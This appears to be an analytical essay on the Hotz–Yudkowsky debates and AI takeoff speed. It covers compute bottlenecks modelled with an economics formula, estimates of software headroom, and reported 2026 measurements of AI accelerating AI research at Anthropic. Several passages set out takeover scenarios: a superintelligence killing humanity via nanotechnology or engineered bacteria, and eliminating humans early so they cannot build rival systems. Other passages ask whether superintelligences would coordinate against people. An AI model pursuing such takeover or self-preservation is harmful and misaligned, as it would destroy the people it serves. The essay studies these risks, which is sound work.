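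### Eight billion brains and one chess program

Hotz also pointed out that human brains together have far more compute than all the world's computers. Matching the compute of eight billion people with A100s would take 240 terawatts, about 70 times the world's electricity supply, whereas the brains themselves run on 0.16 terawatts from food.

Yudkowsky accepted the claim but called it misleading, because people combine their thinking poorly. They discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz said the world would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, even with unlimited practice.

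This is a serious problem for Hotz's way of counting, because the sum of a group's brainpower is a poor guide to how well the group will play chess. By his measure, 50,000 people have 10²¹ FLOP per second, roughly a billion times as much as the desktop computer on which Stockfish can beat them.

Chess may be an unusually bad case for groups, though, because a team can't divide up one deep line of thought as easily as the work of making a phone or running a hospital. Hotz argued that companies and governments are already superintelligences, since they do things that no individual can. Yudkowsky disagreed, because an ordinary person can often point out their mistakes, which nobody can do with Stockfish. Both observations are true. Organisations can do a far wider range of things than individuals, but each of their decisions is hardly any better. An AI that made every decision at Stockfish's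 level would be a new kind of opponent, and humanity's larger total compute would offer limited protection against it.

### Nanotechnology and bacteria

The debate came back to the diamond robots when Hotz asked how AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky said that his argument didn't depend on nanotechnology, though he did expect a superintelligence to use it. Hotz said that designing such machines was a hard search problem. Yudkowsky asked why it would be hard for a superintelligence, and Hotz answered that Yudkowsky couldn't do it. Yudkowsky's inability is poor evidence, since the question is what a much better mind could do.

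Hotz and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hotz stressed that it had learned from existing measurements and had not worked out the shapes from first principles. To him this meant that intelligence needs data from the world. Yudkowsky replied that it had needed no new experiments. AlphaFold therefore shows that a program can find a great deal in old measurements that people had missed, but not that old measurements are enough to design a machine unlike anything in nature.

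Hotz then called self-replication a pipe dream, and Yudkowsky replied "bacteria". Hotz was surprised to hear that a superintelligence might give up silicon for biology. Unlike the self-copying robot he had described to Fridman, a bacterium needs no chip factory and copies itself from simple nutrients, sometimes in under half an hour, so physics plainly allows fast self-replication. Neither man could say how many slow experiments a superintelligence would have to run before it could build its own replicator, and the speed of the takeoff outside the data centre depends heavily on that number.

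### Whether superintelligences would unite against people

Hotz's fallback argument didn't depend on speed. Humans fight wars with each other, so he asked why the machines should all be on one side. He cited the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hotz said that no player can prove it will cooperate, so superintelligences would betray one another for ever. He called this the whole crux of the debate.

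Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences would have every reason to find a solution and be clever enough to do so. Theorists have designed programs that read each other's source code and cooperate once they can prove that the other will do the same. In practice, each program would also have to verify that the code it was reading was the code actually running, and nobody has a general way to guarantee this. Hotz therefore has a point about proof, but people often keep agreements without it because they expect to meet again or can punish cheats. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* makes much the same objection and adds a more damaging one, that AIs which fail to cooperate with each other would not necessarily be friendly to humans.

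Hotz expected AIs to have better things to do than attack people. He argued that an AI in search of matter would take easier targets first, such as Jupiter. Yudkowsky replied that it would deal with humans early, because they can build other superintelligences to compete with it. Patel asked why an AI that had already enclosed the Sun in solar collectors wouldn't come for people afterwards. Hotz said this would be slow, and a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth would bring it sooner, since a process that doubles every year and has used up a thousandth of the available matter will use up the rest in about ten years.

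By the end, Hotz was describing a universe of endless conflict in which machines fight machines and humans fight humans, and he was content with it. He was less content in *My Empire of Dirt* (2026), where he explained that he hadn't believed in AI doom because he "thought more of people" and had assumed that nobody capable would be stupid enough to build such a thing and expect it to serve them. He now believed that Anthropic was doing that. He still didn't expect the end of humanity or a sudden takeoff, but he predicted a third world war, which the takeoff would "not be fast enough to stop".

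## Does limited compute stop AI from speeding up its own research?

Hotz never put a number on how much a shortage of chips would slow down AI researchers who could improve software by themselves. Economists have a formula that can supply one. They use it to predict output from labour and capital, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

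speed = [a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r]^(1/r)

L is research labour, human or artificial, and K is compute. Both equal 1 today, so today's speed is also 1. The weight a sets how much labour matters relative to compute, and r measures how easily one can replace the other. When r is negative, the scarcer input limits research speed, as one oven limits a bakery with a thousand bakers. If that input is compute, research has a compute bottleneck.

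Take a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and a thousandfold rise in L, with K fixed at 1. L^r falls to 0.25, so the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63. Raising that to the power 1/r, which is −5, gives about 10. A thousand times the labour therefore makes research ten times faster. If L grows without limit, the bracket approaches 0.5 and the speed approaches 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. Other values of r give very different ceilings:

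| r | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

These ceilings limit the speed of research but not the level that AI can reach. At 30 times today's speed, ten years of progress would take four months. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress would make algorithms a hundred thousand times more efficient on the same chips. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Even so, compute can slow research, as Hotz says, without ruling out a hard takeoff.

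A fixed delay rules out the most extreme case, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to rapidly approach zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which a finite speed limit may permit for a while.

### How tight is the bottleneck?

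The research organisation Epoch AI argued for a tight limit, in a passage that Forethought quotes. Epoch said it knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing that corresponds to r = −0.4. It concluded that a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought could not tell how Epoch got the tenfold figure. The ceiling alone doesn't produce it, because 5.7 times Aschenbrenner's rate would still be nearly three orders of magnitude of improvement a year. Epoch's conclusion must also depend on ideas getting harder to find.

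Estimates of r from elsewhere in the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these estimates. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover short periods. Over longer periods r looks closer to zero, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever they have plenty of, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed how much more progress the field would make if everyone in it were as good as its top people, and their median answer was six times as much.

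Eight guesses are weak evidence, and an extrapolation too long to trust could be wrong in either direction. Forethought's point about experiments is much stronger. Researchers need compute to run experiments, but better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which raises the limit on further improvements. With unlimited labour and r = −0.4, the speed is 5.7 × K, so if the same chips can run ten times as many useful experiments, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 57.

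A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and these need more compute as the models grow. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has been falling for ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, though the number of researchers grew greatly over those years and may have made up for the fall in possible experiments.

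Forethought thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that limited compute does little to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year. So although Forethought criticizes the bottleneck argument, it thinks this kind of explosion probably won't happen, which puts it closer to Hotz's view than its overall argument suggests.

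### How much room is left

In his debate with Leahy, Hotz guessed that existing methods wasted perhaps a factor of ten. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion.

They started with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, which is about 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They expected that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would need 10²⁹ FLOP of training, or 100,000 times as much. Software could therefore improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. They added 4 to 12 more because software could become more efficient than people, who spend little of their lives in focused study and whose brains evolved without foresight. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with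 a midpoint of 13.

The second step is mostly judgement, and the first depends on the figure used for the brain's compute. Hotz's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would cut the gap between GPT-6 and a person from a factor of 100,000 to about 5,000, which is still 500 times the waste he allowed for. But a gap that large doesn't imply that a single discovery could close it, so this estimate doesn't refute his doubt that one algorithm could be a million times better.

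Davidson and colleagues also expect hardware to improve by about two orders of magnitude with chips of the current kind, and by about six if chips approach the Landauer limit. Producing more chips could add five orders of magnitude using the energy that solar panels could collect on Earth, and another nine using all the Sun's output. Hotz's objections apply in full to these gains, since each requires somebody to build something. The 13 orders of magnitude from software require building nothing except the chips used for experiments.

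### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI has started speeding up its own research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

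The published measurement is a combined benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

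METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This bears directly on Hotz's argument, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

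A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Effective compute depends on both chips and software. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
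2. With r = 0 and equal weights, research speed is the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, which raises the factor to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. Cotra compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside.

A tenfold rise in labour is a poor test of the bottleneck. In the table above, it produces a speed of 2.4 when r is −0.4 and 3.2 when r is 0. Speed has a ceiling of 5.7 in the first case and none in the second, but at this stage the two are still close, and METR's uncertainty is far wider than the difference. Only a value near r = −1 fits METR's estimate badly, since software could then never improve even twice as fast.

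Even that assumes the same amount of compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour with the same compute, but only three times the labour with twice the compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent. He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure is no more certain than METR's 80 percent. But if he is right, the pace of research still depends heavily on chips, and a government could slow it by restricting them.

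### Naam's weak loop and Patel's forecast

AI can speed up its own research without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down.

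If each gain in AI's ability helps it produce a further gain one fifth as large, and so on, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original gain, and the process dies out. It sustains itself only if each gain produces another at least as large. METR's central figures, a 1.9-fold acceleration with 80 percent of the increase due to AI, would correspond to each gain producing another about 0.4 times as large. That ratio is roughly twice the top of Naam's range but still well below 1. It could rise as AI takes over more of the work, but neither estimate measures how fast.

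Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's report, five weeks later, is evidence against that. Mowshowitz says part of the disagreement comes from looking only at public models. Someone who does so can argue that the pace has hardly changed, but the unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, once the leading gradualist, now thinks AIs might take over within six to twelve months.

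Patel, who had moderated Hotz's second debate, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He cites METR's result and Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems by persistence and by combining known ideas. He thinks the same approach suits AI research, because a laboratory can use a new recipe that works even if it has no deep theory of why.

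Listeners objected that AI is still bad at most real jobs. Patel agreed, but answered that AI only has to be good at AI research, which has measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and produces methods that improve AI in general. Others objected that progress depends on data. Patel had paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that data explained more than model design did of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, and AI researchers can work on both without expertise in other fields.

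These replies are fairly convincing about whether AI can do the research, but they don't address a shortage of chips. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the six or so years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In the formula, going six times as fast takes a hundred times today's labour if r is −0.2 and is just out of reach if r is −0.4. The real requirement is higher, since much of the progress in those six years came from bigger computers. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff, which is the opposite of Patel's view and much the same as Hotz's in 2023.

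### What Hotz changed his mind about

In July 2026 Hotz was still making the physical argument. In a geohot post on 11 July, he described suppliers who send the wrong part and chips that warp in the oven. He wrote that a ship from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months, however clever the customer is. The next day, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, he credited AI mostly to Moore's law and general progress in computing, and offered to bet everything he had that there would be no flash in the sky after which everything had changed.

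A chip does spend three months in the factory, but that delay limits software progress only if software has to wait for the chip. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, a laboratory makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six. At 30 times the old pace, it would make seven and a half years' worth.

By 17 November, Hotz was worried about what people would attempt. In *My Empire of Dirt*, he predicted that a world war would start when a company pursuing recursive self-improvement tried to dominate everyone else, and that this would happen too soon for a takeoff to prevent it. He expected China and its allies to win any war that lasted more than a year, because their factories can produce more. A war can begin in a day, so a takeoff too slow to prevent one might still take only months. As a claim about takeoff speed, this is much weaker than his 2023 forecast that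 there would be no superintelligence within ten years.

By 30 November, AI was better than Hotz at more than writing small blocks of code and GPU kernels. He had one model direct a team of others, and they built a server that performed better than one he could have written in a reasonable time. He no longer expected a plateau, partly because brains learn from very little data, so he thought AI must have a lot of room to use data more efficiently. He also wrote that with current hardware and "God tier software" there is "a bit of a powder keg".

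The powder keg is the hardware overhang that Leahy had described to Hotz three years earlier. It weakens one of Hotz's 2023 premises, that existing software wastes perhaps a factor of ten, so no one would get far more out of the chips already installed. Hotz gave no new factor, so he has not conceded that it is a million. He also still holds that matter is slow. In November he was 99 percent sure that no trick of physics would let an AI skip the factories and the ships. But he is less confident than he was that no one will pull far ahead. He prayed that nobody would get an advantage decisive enough to think they could wipe out everyone else, and put the chance at "unlikely, but it's not 0".
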